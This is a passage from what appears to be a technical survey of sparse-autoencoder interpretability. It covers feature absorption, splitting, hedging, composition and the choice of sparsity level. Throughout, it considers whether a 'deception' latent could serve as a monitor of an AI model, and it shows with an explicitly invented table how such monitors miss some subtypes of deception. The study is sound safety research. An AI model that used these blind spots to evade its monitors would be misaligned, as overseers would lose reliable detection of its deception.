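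Spelling has exact labels, and the model knows the answers. The cause of absorption is general, because the proof depends on a hierarchy and a penalty for firing, whatever the concepts are. We therefore have good reason to expect some absorption in a concept such as deception, but we can't infer from this how much.

The absorption rate for deception could differ from the rate for first letters for several reasons. "Short" always starts with S, but a child of "deception", such as "false claim about test results", may sometimes appear in honest mistakes. In the toy experiments, such exceptions weakened absorption. Every word also has a first letter, and many of the children are common words with their own latents. Deception is presumably much rarer, and it can extend over a whole conversation, so there may be no single token to check for it.

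Even for spelling, the human label doesn't quite match what the dictionary learned. Zhang, Lin and colleagues found that the latents for a letter often respond to that letter near the start of a word. The latent for B also fires on "getBean" and "listBox". Some misses are not absorption. Many of the missed words were not English, such as Indonesian verbs beginning with *ber-*, and the model itself represents their first letter only weakly.

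The best evidence from other hierarchies comes from Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, who measured absorption in families of related concepts in GPT-2. They compared ordinary SAEs with a design of their own, in which latents work in groups. Both showed absorption in these families, and the ordinary SAEs showed more of it, so absorption is not a quirk of spelling. (Zhang and colleagues studied 50 families in *HiPACE*, but mainly to test when related concepts merge.)

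Dalili and Mahdavi's results also suggest that spelling tests are a poor guide to how much absorption affects other concepts. At an L0 of 30, reducing the groups in their design from six latents to two cut first-letter absorption from 14.9% to 7.7%, but raised absorption in the concept families from 7.9% to 19.3%. With groups of two, raising the L0 from 30 to 240 increased family absorption to 78.9%, even though a higher L0 reduces first-letter absorption in ordinary SAEs. Some of this may not be absorption in the sense of the proof, because no single latent could represent all of a concept that occupies several dimensions, as the months of the year do in some models. Still, choosing among these dictionaries by spelling score could easily lead to the wrong choice for another concept.

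### Checking recall on subtypes

It is safer to measure the concept one cares about, and at least for spelling, this requires only labels and activations, not ablations or even a probe direction. Zhang, Lin and colleagues also tried a simpler count, in which a word is absorbed if a more specific latent for the letter fires and no main latent does. Across their TopK SAEs, this count had a correlation of 0.975 with the stricter test. The correlation rose to 0.993 when they also chose the main latents without a probe, by comparing each latent's average activation on words with and without the letter.

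For a concept such as deception, absorption can be measured by dividing the concept into subtypes and measuring the latent's recall on each. A reviewer approving a "deception" monitor could start by listing the kinds of deception that matter to her, before she looks at what the latent catches. Common kinds belong on the list along with obscure ones, because absorption reduces the sparsity penalty more when the subtype is common. She then collects labelled transcripts of each kind, without using the latent to find them, and adds similar honest transcripts to measure false alarms. She can use half of the data to choose the latents and train a probe, and the other half to test them.

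An invented result might look like this:

| Subtype | Test transcripts | Probe catches | Latent catches, of those | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims about money | 100 | 95 | 90 | 0.95 |
| False claims about test results | 100 | 92 | 23 | 0.25 |
| Silence about a known fault | 100 | 60 | 48 | 0.80 |

Overall recall in this test is 161/247, or 0.65, which reflects a large gap in an otherwise good detector rather than mediocre performance throughout. If nine in ten deceptions in real use were about money and the other two kinds were equally common, overall recall would be about 0.91 and the gap would be easy to overlook. The problem in the third row is different, because the probe itself misses 40 of the 100 transcripts. The model may not represent those cases as deception, or the probe may have had too few examples to learn from. Those 40 still count as misses for the monitor,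 even though the dictionary may not be the cause.

A transcript should count as caught only if the latent exceeds the threshold that the real alarm will use, since partial absorption can leave a latent firing too weakly to trigger the alarm. For long transcripts, the reviewer can use the latent's highest activation on any token, provided she does the same for the honest transcripts. Even if the latent catches all 50 sampled transcripts of some subtype, its true miss rate could be as high as about 6% because the sample is small.

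Low recall on a subtype can have causes other than absorption. To find the cause, the reviewer can look for latents that fire on the missed transcripts but rarely on the other subtypes, and calculate how much each contributes to the reconstruction along the probe's direction. If one of them contributes a large share, absorption is the likely explanation, and she can add that latent to the monitor and test it on new transcripts. If no latent contributes much, the reconstruction probably omits that part of the activation, and a monitor for those cases would have to read the activation directly.

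## Choosing the dictionary's size: when concepts split

A reviewer whose "deception" latent misses some kinds of deception could try a dictionary of a different size. A small dictionary might have one latent for deception in general but lack latents for rarer concepts, while a large one might have a latent for each kind of lie but no general one. Researchers disagree about whether any size avoids both problems.

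### Splitting and the test for it

Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic first described splitting in 2023. One of their smaller dictionaries had a single latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as a string of letters and digits. A larger dictionary had three, for the letters, the digits and encoded text in such strings. A general latent for mathematical writing also split into latents for particular kinds of mathematics. The team suggested that a large enough dictionary might find the model's true features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) argue against this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*.

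The usual test for splitting needs only one dictionary. In the second step of their absorption procedure, Chanin and colleagues count a split if adding one more latent raises a *k*-sparse probe's F1 by more than 0.03. The letter L is a clear case, with separate lowercase and capital latents (7112 and 7657 in their dictionary). A probe that can use both does much better than a probe limited to one. For the letter N, extra latents barely change F1, which suggests that N has not split. Splits were more common at lower L0 across the Gemma Scope dictionaries.

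The threshold also determines whether a case counts as a split or as absorption. Suppose a general latent has no false alarms and catches 80% of a concept's cases, which gives an F1 of 0.89. A second latent without false alarms must catch another 5% of the concept's cases to raise F1 by 0.03. A common subtype with its own latent therefore counts as a split, while a single word such as "short" falls below the threshold and counts as absorption, even if the same pressure towards sparsity caused both. In practice, the probe therefore lists the large pieces of a concept but omits the small ones.

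### When a split does no harm

The split between "l" and "L" causes an analyst almost no trouble. Anyone who wants "starts with L" can check whether either latent fires, and anyone interested in capital letters already has a latent for them. Similarly, a monitor can raise an alarm when any of several "deception" latents fires. This produces more false alarms, since ten latents that each fire on 0.1% of honest transcripts could together flag up to 1% of them.

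The trick fails if the pieces together don't cover the whole concept. A dictionary might have latents for lies about money and lies about test results but none for lies about one's intentions. Or it might have hundreds of pieces, too many for anyone to list. In both cases the dictionary has lost the general concept, which is worse than splitting it.

A *k*-sparse probe can help tell these situations apart. If two or three latents bring F1 close to an ordinary linear probe's, the split is harmless for detection. If F1 levels off well below the linear probe's, or is still rising slowly as *k* passes 50, no short list of latents represents the concept. As with absorption, the analyst has to check each subtype separately.

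More width does not always help. Zhang, Lin and colleagues prove a limit for groups of latents in a ReLU SAE that detect a concept by all firing at once. If another dog's activation vector, such as a terrier's, is a weighted average of poodle vectors, no number of latents used in this way can detect every poodle without also detecting that dog. The authors expect this to be a particular problem for hierarchies, where a child concept has to be separated from the rest of its parent.

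### The case that no size is right

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete (it leaves nothing out) and atomic (none of its members breaks down into simpler ones). They argue that SAEs do not find such a set at any width.

Stitching tests whether a dictionary is complete by adding latents to it from a larger one. If adding a latent improves the reconstruction, the latent carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked, and it is called a novel latent. If adding it makes the reconstruction worse, the latent repeats information that the smaller dictionary already had. This second kind is called a reconstruction latent, and it has to replace its counterparts in the smaller dictionary instead of joining them.

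Leask and colleagues applied this to eight dictionaries for GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and to two Gemma Scope dictionaries. Trying every combination would have taken too long, so they used a shortcut. In GPT-2, they counted a latent as novel if its decoder column had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every column of the smaller dictionary. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 were novel compared with the smallest.

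One of these features fires on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest counterparts in the smaller dictionary have a similarity of only about 0.3. On inputs where the feature fires, the smaller dictionary's reconstruction error is 3.29, compared with 2.70 on other inputs. The larger dictionary's error also rises, but only half as much. The smaller dictionary therefore seems to have missed "make sure" altogether, rather than representing it too coarsely.

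Widening a dictionary therefore adds novel latents, which raise L0 and reduce the error, and swaps in reconstruction latents, which usually lower L0 again because they represent old information with fewer active latents. The error fell with every doubling, from 2.72 at 768 latents to 1.14 at 98,304, so none of these dictionaries was complete.

### Composition

Some reconstruction latents resembled several latents of the smaller dictionary. If a latent had simply split, each new latent should resemble only the one it came from. Leask and colleagues suggest that the larger dictionary had combined concepts.

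Their example is a model that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can use six latents, one for each colour and each shape, two of which fire for a blue square. A larger dictionary can use nine, one for each combination, so that only one fires. The reconstruction stays perfect while the L1 penalty falls, as with the "poodle" latent that also writes "animal" and "dog".

Like absorption, composition uses one fewer active latent, but it doesn't require a hierarchy, because it can combine features that vary independently, such as colour and shape. It does need more latents in total. Ten colours and ten breeds of dog take 20 latents if represented separately and 100 if every combination has its own. The SAE in Chanin and colleagues' first toy experiment had only four latents, leaving none for combinations, which may be why it recovered four independent features perfectly.

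To look for composition in GPT-2, Leask and colleagues trained a second, much smaller SAE to rebuild the 49,152 decoder columns of another SAE. This meta-SAE has 2,304 latents, called meta-latents, and uses four on average to rebuild each column. The column for "Albert Einstein" broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German things, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The column for the Android operating system broke down into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

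Two tests support these breakdowns. In the first, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked which of five latents they belonged to. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% by guessing. The second test showed that the meta-latents resembled the latents of an ordinary dictionary of similar size. When the researchers replaced the meta-latents' directions with their nearest counterparts from such a dictionary and retrained the encoder, the reconstruction became only slightly worse.

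But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder columns, so these breakdowns leave out nearly half of it. The Einstein example also doesn't distinguish composition from absorption. Einstein was always a scientist and always famous, and his name always starts with E, so these are parents of "Einstein" rather than independent features. An absorbing "poodle" latent would break down into "dog" and "poodle" the same way. The model could also have a separate "Einstein" feature and store it close to related ones. The experiment is good evidence that many latents' directions have recognisable parts, but weaker evidence that the model uses only those parts.

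### Same size, different seed

If choosing the right size were enough to find the right dictionary, two dictionaries of that size should agree. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed, which sets an SAE's starting weights.

Latents have no fixed order, so the researchers first paired the latents of one dictionary with those of the other, maximizing the overall similarity of the pairs. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder row and decoder column both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same partner. Only 42% of latents were shared between two dictionaries of about 32,000 latents for a layer of Pythia 160M, a small open model, and 30% between dictionaries of 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B.

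Training more dictionaries reduces the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine dictionaries trained on the Pythia layer from different seeds, about 35% of the latents in one still had no partner in any of the other eight. Many of these latents had clear meanings. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a description of it predicted its firing well, yet the latent it was paired with in a second dictionary was nearly unrelated. A single training run can therefore miss concepts that another run would have found.

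Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in wider dictionaries and in those with a larger number of active latents, and more overlap after longer training. SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed with each other more than TopK SAEs did. Paulo and Belrose doubt that absorption is the main cause of the differences, because activating more latents reduces absorption but also reduced the overlap.

Newer work makes the disagreement look less serious. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK dictionaries of 16,384 latents on layer 7 of GPT-2 and counted how often each latent of one dictionary had a match in the others. The average was about 75%. Most latents had a match in nearly every other dictionary, a smaller group had a match in almost none, and few fell in between. The average is higher partly because Gerasimov and colleagues used an easier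 criterion, comparing only decoder columns, but they also used a different model and a smaller dictionary.

The unstable latents, those that seldom reappeared, also mattered less. They fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones, and tended to respond to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. Gerasimov and colleagues silenced four unstable latents for every stable one to offset their lower firing rate, but silencing the unstable ones still did much less damage to the reconstruction and the model's predictions.

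They attribute this to the unstable latents of different dictionaries covering the same region of activation space but dividing it along different axes. A plane has infinitely many pairs of perpendicular axes, and if none fits the data better than the rest, the random seed determines which pair a dictionary learns. They found that the unstable latents of one dictionary span nearly the same space as those of another, which supports this explanation. On this account, the information is reproducible, but an analyst who names an individual unstable latent is naming an arbitrary axis.

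This suggests a low-compute check for the reviewer, who can train a second dictionary with a new seed and see whether the "deception" latent reappears. If it doesn't, it is a poor basis for a monitor. Even if it does, it may still have gaps, because absorption lowers the loss whatever the seed, so both dictionaries could easily have the same gaps.

### The case for larger dictionaries

Peng and colleagues defend the original hope. Assuming the linear representation hypothesis, they prove what they call the recovery principle: a dictionary with a suitable number of active latents finds the model's most common features first, and larger dictionaries find more of them. On this view, small and large dictionaries differ because the small ones stop earlier in the same list of features.

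This is because latents for combinations are inflexible. Suppose a dictionary has a "black poodle" latent but no separate latents for "black" and "poodle". To rebuild a white poodle, it needs a second latent that cancels the black, so it uses two latents when "white" and "poodle" would have worked as well. A dictionary too small to hold every combination does better with latents for the individual concepts.

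More exactly, let $p_i$ be the share of inputs on which atom *i* is present, and let $T(m)$ be the sum of these shares over all atoms except the *m* most common. A dictionary with *m* latents recovers atom *i* if

$$p_i \ge C\,T(m)$$

where *C* is a constant that doesn't depend on *m*. As the dictionary grows, less is left over, $T(m)$ shrinks, and rarer atoms pass the test. The guarantee is weak. If the frequency of the *i*-th most common atom falls as $1/i^2$, the number of atoms it covers grows only with the square root of *m*, so a dictionary four times as large is sure of only twice as many. Simulated dictionaries recovered far more than that.

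The principle leads to three predictions, which the researchers tested on two embedding models, one from Google and one from Nvidia. An embedding model turns a whole text into a single vector, which lets a search engine compare texts. For each model, the researchers trained TopK dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on about 90 million texts, raising *k* from 32 in the smallest to 128 in the largest.

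The first prediction is that many latents of a small dictionary will have a match in every larger one. In the 4,096-latent dictionaries, 72.6% of the directions for Google's model and 69.4% for Nvidia's had such a match, again defined as a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. When the researchers instead compared which texts the latents fire on and how strongly, the shares were 60% and 66%. In larger dictionaries, common latents were much more likely to persist than rare ones, as the theory predicts.

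The second is that dictionaries trained on different data should share the atoms common to both. The researchers split their texts in several ways, for instance by whether a dataset draws on Wikipedia. Between 26% and 59% of directions had a match across training sets. For comparison, they ran principal component analysis, an older method that finds the perpendicular directions along which data vary most. At most 15% of its directions matched, and usually almost none did. Similar data alone therefore do not explain the overlap, although principal components are a weak baseline, because they must all be perpendicular and are not expected to match single concepts.

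The third prediction is that a parent concept that disappears as a dictionary grows should come back when the dictionary grows further. For example, a family of features might contain "pet", "cat" and "dog". A dictionary with one latent for this family learns a blend that is mostly "pet" and fires on both animals. With two latents, it learns "pet and cat" and "pet and dog", and no latent fires on pets in general. With three, it can learn "pet", "cat" and "dog" separately.

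This happened with words that start with A. For each two-letter beginning, the table shows the share of words that the best "starts with A" latent caught in dictionaries for Google's model.

| Width | *k* | "ah" words | "ab" words | "ap" words | "as" words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 2,048 | 32 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 131,072 | 128 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

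At 2,048 latents, the dictionary had separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as", and each of their decoder columns included part of the "starts with A" direction. It had no latent for "ah", the only group without a gap. Absorption would produce this pattern. At 131,072 latents, the dictionary had latents for all four groups and also a nearly complete general latent.

The average F1 was highest at one of the two largest dictionary sizes for every level of the hierarchy, across 242 word beginnings, 93 countries and continents, and 499 groups of living things. The largest dictionary for Google's model also contained more than 100,000 pairs of latents that look like a parent and its child, such as "potatoes" and "hash browns".

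### Width or sparsity?

The table's comparison is confounded because the largest dictionary could use four times as many active latents per text as the other two. When Peng and colleagues gave the smaller dictionaries *k* = 128 as well, the dip disappeared. They conclude that splitting may result mainly from allowing too few active latents.

That finding changes the meaning of the third prediction. If a parent never disappears at *k* = 128, greater width can't explain its return. The researchers didn't train a dictionary of 131,072 latents with *k* = 32, which would have helped separate the effects of width and *k*. Intact general latents in that dictionary would mean that width alone had restored them, while remaining gaps would mean that *k* was responsible.

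Raising *k* also reduced the share of directions in the 4,096-latent dictionaries that persisted in every larger dictionary, from 72.6% to 58.7% for Google's model and from 69.4% to 63.6% for Nvidia's. The setting that kept the parents whole therefore weakened the evidence for the first prediction. Most directions still persisted, but the figure of "about 70%" depends on how the researchers chose *k* at each size.

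### How much the two sides disagree

Some of the results are more compatible than the papers' titles suggest, because a stable core of common concepts can coexist with many latents that depend on the seed. Peng and colleagues also trained pairs of dictionaries with different seeds and found that 87% of directions matched at 4,096 latents but only 54.5% at 32,768, which agrees with Paulo and Belrose's finding that wider dictionaries share less. The roughly 3,000 directions that persisted from the 4,096-latent dictionary for Google's model make up just over 2% of the largest dictionary.

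The two sides also make different assumptions. The recovery principle covers dictionaries with fewer latents than there are atoms, and it does not reward using fewer active latents than an input has features. Composition is favored when a dictionary has spare latents and there is a reward for keeping fewer latents active. Both accounts could be right under their own conditions, so the practical question is which conditions hold in a language model.

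It is still disputed whether the persistent latents are complete detectors of single concepts. Comparing their directions cannot settle this, because a "dog" latent that misses every poodle can still write exactly the right direction. Comparing activations is a stricter test, but still a lenient one. If two latents for a rare concept fire at the same constant strength, and one misses half the cases the other detects, their correlation is about √0.5, or 0.71, just above the researchers' threshold of 0.7.

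The parent and child pairs have a similar weakness. A parent had to fire on at least roughly 70% of the texts where its child fired, so it could fail to fire on more than a quarter of them. The F1 scores are better evidence because they come from labelled examples that the researchers had not used to choose the latents.

Peng and colleagues' vectors each summarise a whole text, while Chanin and colleagues measured absorption in a language model's vectors for single tokens. Those token vectors also carry information that later layers use, such as grammar and position, so they may contain many more features at once. A *k* that is right for whole-text vectors could be far too low for token vectors. In the Gemma dictionaries, absorption got worse as width increased, up to a million latents.

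Peng and colleagues reply that such dictionaries have too few active latents. They say the same of Anthropic's dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, where a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge has neighbours for other San Francisco landmarks, such as Alcatraz. They think these latents are mixtures that share a San Francisco feature. In their own dictionaries, the typical similarity between the latents for words starting with A and its two-letter beginnings fell from 0.14 at 32,768 latents to 0.01 at 131,072.

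The reply is plausible, and toy experiments with the wrong L0 support it. But the theory is hard to refute if any failure can count as a sign that *k* was too low. Also, at high L0 in Gemma, the first-letter latents stopped missing words that start with their letter but fired on far too many others. To test the theory fairly, researchers have to fix the rule for choosing *k* beforehand and report precision along with recall.

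### An experiment that would decide

Peng and colleagues suggest testing their predictions next on the main activation vectors inside language models. A good test would train dictionaries on several layers of a model such as Gemma-2-2B, with widths from about 4,000 latents to a million or more. It would train each width at a range of L0 values, so that some wide dictionaries have few active latents and some narrow ones have many, and repeat each setting with several seeds. Wider dictionaries would need longer training, because otherwise a failure could mean only that they hadn't finished learning.

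The researchers would mainly measure a general latent's recall on each of its subtypes, alongside its precision. Spelling is a convenient start, but the test should also include hierarchies of meaning, such as animals, professions or kinds of false statement, because scores on spelling are poor predictors of scores on other concepts. It should also include pairs of independent properties, such as colour and shape, to detect composition. The researchers would choose L0 by a rule that doesn't use the labels, and publish the rule before they look at the results.

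If Peng and colleagues are right, then at the L0 chosen by that rule, general latents should keep high recall and precision as width grows, while more of their children gain latents of their own. The same general latents should also appear under every seed. If recall on subtypes keeps falling with width wherever precision is acceptable, larger dictionaries will not solve the problem and the training objective has to change. Recall may instead depend almost entirely on L0 rather than width. The dip's disappearance at *k* = 128 makes this a serious possibility, in which case anyone training a dictionary should settle L0 before choosing its size.

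## Choosing the sparsity level: when related concepts merge

If a dictionary has fewer latents than the model has features, a latent that should stand for one concept picks up parts of others that tend to appear with it. The same happens if the dictionary has enough latents but too few of them can fire on each input. This fault is different from absorption, and some changes that reduce one make the other worse.

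### One latent for two features

In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) studied what happens when an SAE has too few latents, and named the result hedging. The smallest case has two features and one latent. As in the absorption proof, "dog" has direction $v_1$, "poodle" has the perpendicular direction $v_2$, both have strength 1, and "poodle" never appears without "dog". Suppose 30% of inputs contain a dog of another breed and 10% contain a poodle. The SAE has no biases, and its encoder and decoder share one vector *d* of length one.

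The faithful choice is $d = v_1$. The alternative is to tilt *d* towards "poodle" by an angle θ:

$$d = \cos\theta\, v_1 + \sin\theta\, v_2$$

On another breed, the latent fires at cos θ and the squared error is sin²θ. On a poodle, it fires at cos θ + sin θ and the error is 1 − sin 2θ. The expected error is therefore

$$0.3\,\sin^2\theta + 0.1\,(1 - \sin 2\theta)$$

With no tilt this is 0.100, all of it from poodles. It is lowest at about 17°, where it comes to 0.070 and the latent contains 0.96 of "dog" and 0.29 of "poodle". A slight tilt costs almost nothing on other breeds, because sin²θ is tiny for a small angle, while the gain on poodles grows in proportion to the angle. Some mixing therefore lowers the error however rare poodles are. If $p_{10}$ is the share of inputs with another breed and $p_{11}$ the share with a poodle, the best angle satisfies

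$$\tan 2\theta = \frac{2\,p_{11}}{p_{10}}$$

If three quarters of the dogs were poodles, the angle would be 40° and the latent would be close to an equal mixture.

Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE with one latent on data where the parent feature appeared on 25% of inputs and the child on a fifth of those. The formula predicts that the child's share of the latent will be 0.24 times the parent's, and they found about a quarter. A heavier L1 penalty did not prevent the mixing. The child appears only when the parent does, so the mixed latent fires on the same inputs as one that represents only the parent.

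Hedging can also occur without a hierarchy. When the second feature could appear alone but was more likely to appear with the first, the latent still picked up some of the second feature. In this case, a high enough sparsity penalty prevented the mixing, because the mixed latent would have fired more often. When the second feature was more likely to appear without the first, the latent picked up a negative amount of it, and no penalty helped. With two latents, the SAE recovered both features exactly in each of these cases, so the shortage of latents caused the hedging.

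When the features were independent, the latent represented only the first one. The SAE put the second feature's average into its decoder bias, a constant vector that it adds to every reconstruction.

### Merged concepts and gaps in recall

The table compares the two faults for a "dog" latent.

| | Hedging | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| What favours it | Lower reconstruction error | Fewer or weaker active latents |
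| Relation between the features | Any correlation | A hierarchy, or nearly one |
| Effect of a wider dictionary | Less hedging | More absorption |
| Encoder of the "dog" latent | Adds some "poodle" | Subtracts some "poodle" |
| Decoder of the "dog" latent | Adds some "poodle" | Pure "dog" |
| Separate "poodle" latent | None | Present, and also writes "dog" |

The hedged "dog" latent fires on every dog, so its recall has no gap. It fires more strongly on poodles (1.25) than on other breeds (0.96), but an analyst cannot cleanly tell from its activation which of the two features is present.

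False alarms appear when the second feature can occur alone. If the same latent mixed in "leash" instead of "poodle", it would fire at 0.29 on a leash without a dog. A higher alarm threshold would remove some of these false alarms but would also miss cases where the intended feature is weak. Negative mixing can also cause misses, because the unwanted feature lowers the latent's activation.

An analyst can compare a general latent's encoder row with its decoder column to help distinguish hedging from absorption. Hedging is more likely if both contain a specific concept, and absorption is more likely if the encoder subtracts a concept that the decoder lacks. In a real dictionary this is only a hint, because an encoder may also subtract directions that happen to overlap with its own.

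Anyone who shrinks a dictionary to avoid absorption should expect more hedging. (Nested training, which a later section covers, can partly balance the two.)

A merged latent may accurately reflect the model. When two concepts almost always occur together, the model itself may store them along one direction, and splitting them would then misdescribe it.

### Hedging in language models

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so Chanin and colleagues measured hedging indirectly. They trained an SAE on 250 million tokens, then added 64 new latents and trained it on another 250 million. For comparison, they trained a copy without the new latents on the same additional tokens. If an old latent contained part of a concept that now has its own latent, it should lose that part, and its decoder column should differ from the copy's along the new latents' directions. The hedging degree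 is the average size of this difference, minus the same figure for 64 random directions. Absorption should not affect it, because absorption does not change the parent latent's decoder column.

On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the researchers tried widths from 128 to 65,536 latents. The hedging degree was much higher at widths of 4,096 or less, and it was still above zero at the largest width. L0 had far less effect, though BatchTopK SAEs hedged somewhat more when L0 was very low.

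The trend with width is good evidence for the theory. The fact that the measure never reached zero is weaker evidence, because trained latents, unlike random directions, tend to point where activations vary most, so ordinary drift during training may overlap more with them.

In one example, the researchers added a latent to an SAE with 8,192 latents, and it came to fire on links to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost the most of the new latent's direction was one for "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly for such links.

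Artificial data make it possible to check dictionaries against known features. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso strengthened the correlations between features and found that reconstruction improved while F1 fell slightly, as expected from hedging. The best of these deliberately narrow dictionaries reached an average F1 of about 0.88, compared with 0.974 for linear probes on the same activations.

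### Too few active latents, or too many

Enough latents are no help if the SAE may not use them. For a second toy model, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, generated activations from 50 perpendicular features with random correlations. On average 11 features were active at once, which the authors call the true L0. They trained BatchTopK SAEs with 50 latents, one for each feature, at three values of L0:

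- At 11, the SAE recovered every feature.
- At 5, every latent mixed in parts of other features, and those for common features suffered most.
- At 18, some latents were mixtures but many were still correct.

At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73. An SAE that the researchers built from the true features, limited to five latents per input, had an error of 4.88. Training to minimize this error therefore favors the wrong dictionary over the correct one.

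The reason is much the same as for the single latent. Suppose latent *i* fires on an input where feature *j* is also present, but latent *j* doesn't make the cut. If latent *i* tilts slightly towards feature *j*, by an amount ε, the expected error changes at the rate

$$-2\,P(A)\,\mathbb{E}[\,m_i m_j \mid A\,]$$

where *A* is the set of such inputs and $m_i$ and $m_j$ are the strengths of the two features. The cost on all other inputs grows only with ε². The correct dictionary is therefore not even a local minimum once some inputs have more active features than the SAE may use, and training will move away from it even if it starts there.

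An L0 slightly below the true value is enough to make an SAE mix features. In a model with five features and a true L0 of 2, an SAE that started from the correct dictionary began mixing them at an L0 of 1.8. Its latents gained positive components of features that tended to occur with their own, negative components of features that tended not to, and no components of uncorrelated features. In a language model, a latent for French poetry could in this way gain a meaningless negative "Harry Potter" component.

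The proof assumes only that features sometimes occur together, but in the experiment features mixed only when they were correlated. This is probably because the proof covers SAEs without biases. A decoder bias can supply the average amount of a missing feature, as it did for the independent features above, so mixing helps only when features are correlated.

Setting L0 too high can also damage latents. The blog post *l0 is not a neutral hyperparameter* describes a similar toy model with 20 features and a true L0 of about 5. At an L0 of 6 a few latents were slightly wrong, but at 8 most were badly wrong. According to the post, this happens because an SAE with more latents than it needs can reconstruct perfectly in several ways, and training may settle on any of them. Latents for rare features went wrong first, and there was no systematic mixing of features.

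An SAE recovers the correct features more easily when L0 starts too high than when it starts too low. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs on the 50-feature model while moving L0 gradually to 11. An SAE that started at an L0 of 20 ended with the correct features, but one that started at 2 still had many wrong ones.

This undermines the common practice of comparing SAE designs by plotting reconstruction error against L0 and preferring the lower curve. When L0 is set below its true value, a design that found exactly the right features would have higher error than one that merged related features.

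### Finding the right L0

Mixing leaves a trace that an analyst can measure without labels. If many latents contain a little of the same feature, their decoder columns resemble each other. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore average the absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of the *h* columns:

$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{1}{\binom{h}{2}} \sum_{i<j} |\cos(d_i, d_j)|$$

Two otherwise perpendicular columns that each contain 0.3 of a shared feature have a similarity of 0.09, where pure columns would have zero. In the 50-feature model, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at the true L0 of 11.

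The right L0 also depends on width. With 25 latents for the same 50 features, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at about 7.6, the average number of active features among the 25 most common. The latents were cleanest there, though hedging still spoiled them a little. A wider dictionary therefore needs a higher L0, and trainers who raise the width alone may create the very shortage they hoped to cure. (This fits the finding that parent concepts can return at large widths when *k* rises too.)

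The signal is less sharp in language models. The researchers trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on layer 5 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 7 of Llama-3.2-1B. For Llama, $c_{\text{dec}}$ had a clear minimum. For Gemma, it rose steeply at low L0 but was nearly flat over a wide range above that. In both models, the elbow just above the steep part was at an L0 of around 200, where *k*-sparse probes also did best on a benchmark of over 100 classification tasks. This agreement matters because $c_{\text{dec}}$ is computed without the labels that the probes use.

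A high L0 harmed JumpReLU SAEs less than BatchTopK SAEs, probably because JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate threshold for each latent. In the toy model, their L0 also stayed near the true value over a wide range of penalty weights.

### Are common dictionaries too sparse?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most SAEs have too low an L0. They found that most SAEs on Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring dictionaries, have an L0 below 100. Their analysis suggests that the L0 should be 200 to 250 for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

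Newer releases use similar L0s. According to *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), the dictionaries in Gemma Scope 2, for Google's Gemma 3 models, come in three versions with target L0s of about 10 to 20, 30 to 60 and 60 to 150. These are Matryoshka SAEs for different models, so the figure of 200 may not apply to them, but the sparsest version has a tenth of that L0 or less.

The spelling results suggest a lower L0. First-letter latents in Gemma-2-2B did best at an L0 between 25 and 100, and had too many false alarms above that. Part of the difference may come from the probes. On layer 12, the probes could combine 16 latents, which can compensate for false alarms by any one of them. A monitor that relies on a single latent can't compensate this way.

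A single L0 may also not suit every latent in a dictionary. At an L0 of 750, most of the BatchTopK latents on layer 12 seemed cleaner than at 200, but others responded strongly to too many inputs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that 750 is too high for some latents and too low for others. An L0 of 10 or 20 is probably too low for a layer of a language model, but 200 is only a starting point for the search.

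### When one parent direction is cheaper

With a sparsity penalty, the trainer sets the penalty weight λ, and L0 follows from it. In *HiPACE*, Zhang and colleagues calculate how large λ must be before replacing a family of latents with one lowers the training loss. They call this merging "absorption". It leaves no gap in recall, because a merged "fruit" latent fires on apples, bananas and pears, but no latent distinguishes between them.

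In their model, each child's direction is the parent's direction plus α times a direction of its own, and all these directions are perpendicular. Suppose that *k* = 3 children are active on an input and α² = 0.5. Three separate latents reconstruct the input exactly and cost 3λ. A single "fruit" latent costs λ, but it leaves out each child's own part, for an error of 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. The two options cost the same when 3λ = λ + 1.5, which gives

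$$\lambda_c = \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1} = \frac{0.5 \times 3}{2} = 0.75$$

At λ = 0.6, separate latents give a loss of 1.8 and a shared latent gives 2.1, so the children stay separate. At λ = 1, the losses are 3 and 2.5, so the children merge. The threshold for merging falls as more children are active together, from 1 for two children towards 0.5 for many. With only one child active there is no threshold, because a shared latent would not reduce the loss. This limits where the formula applies, since a token such as "apple" usually activates only one member of its family.

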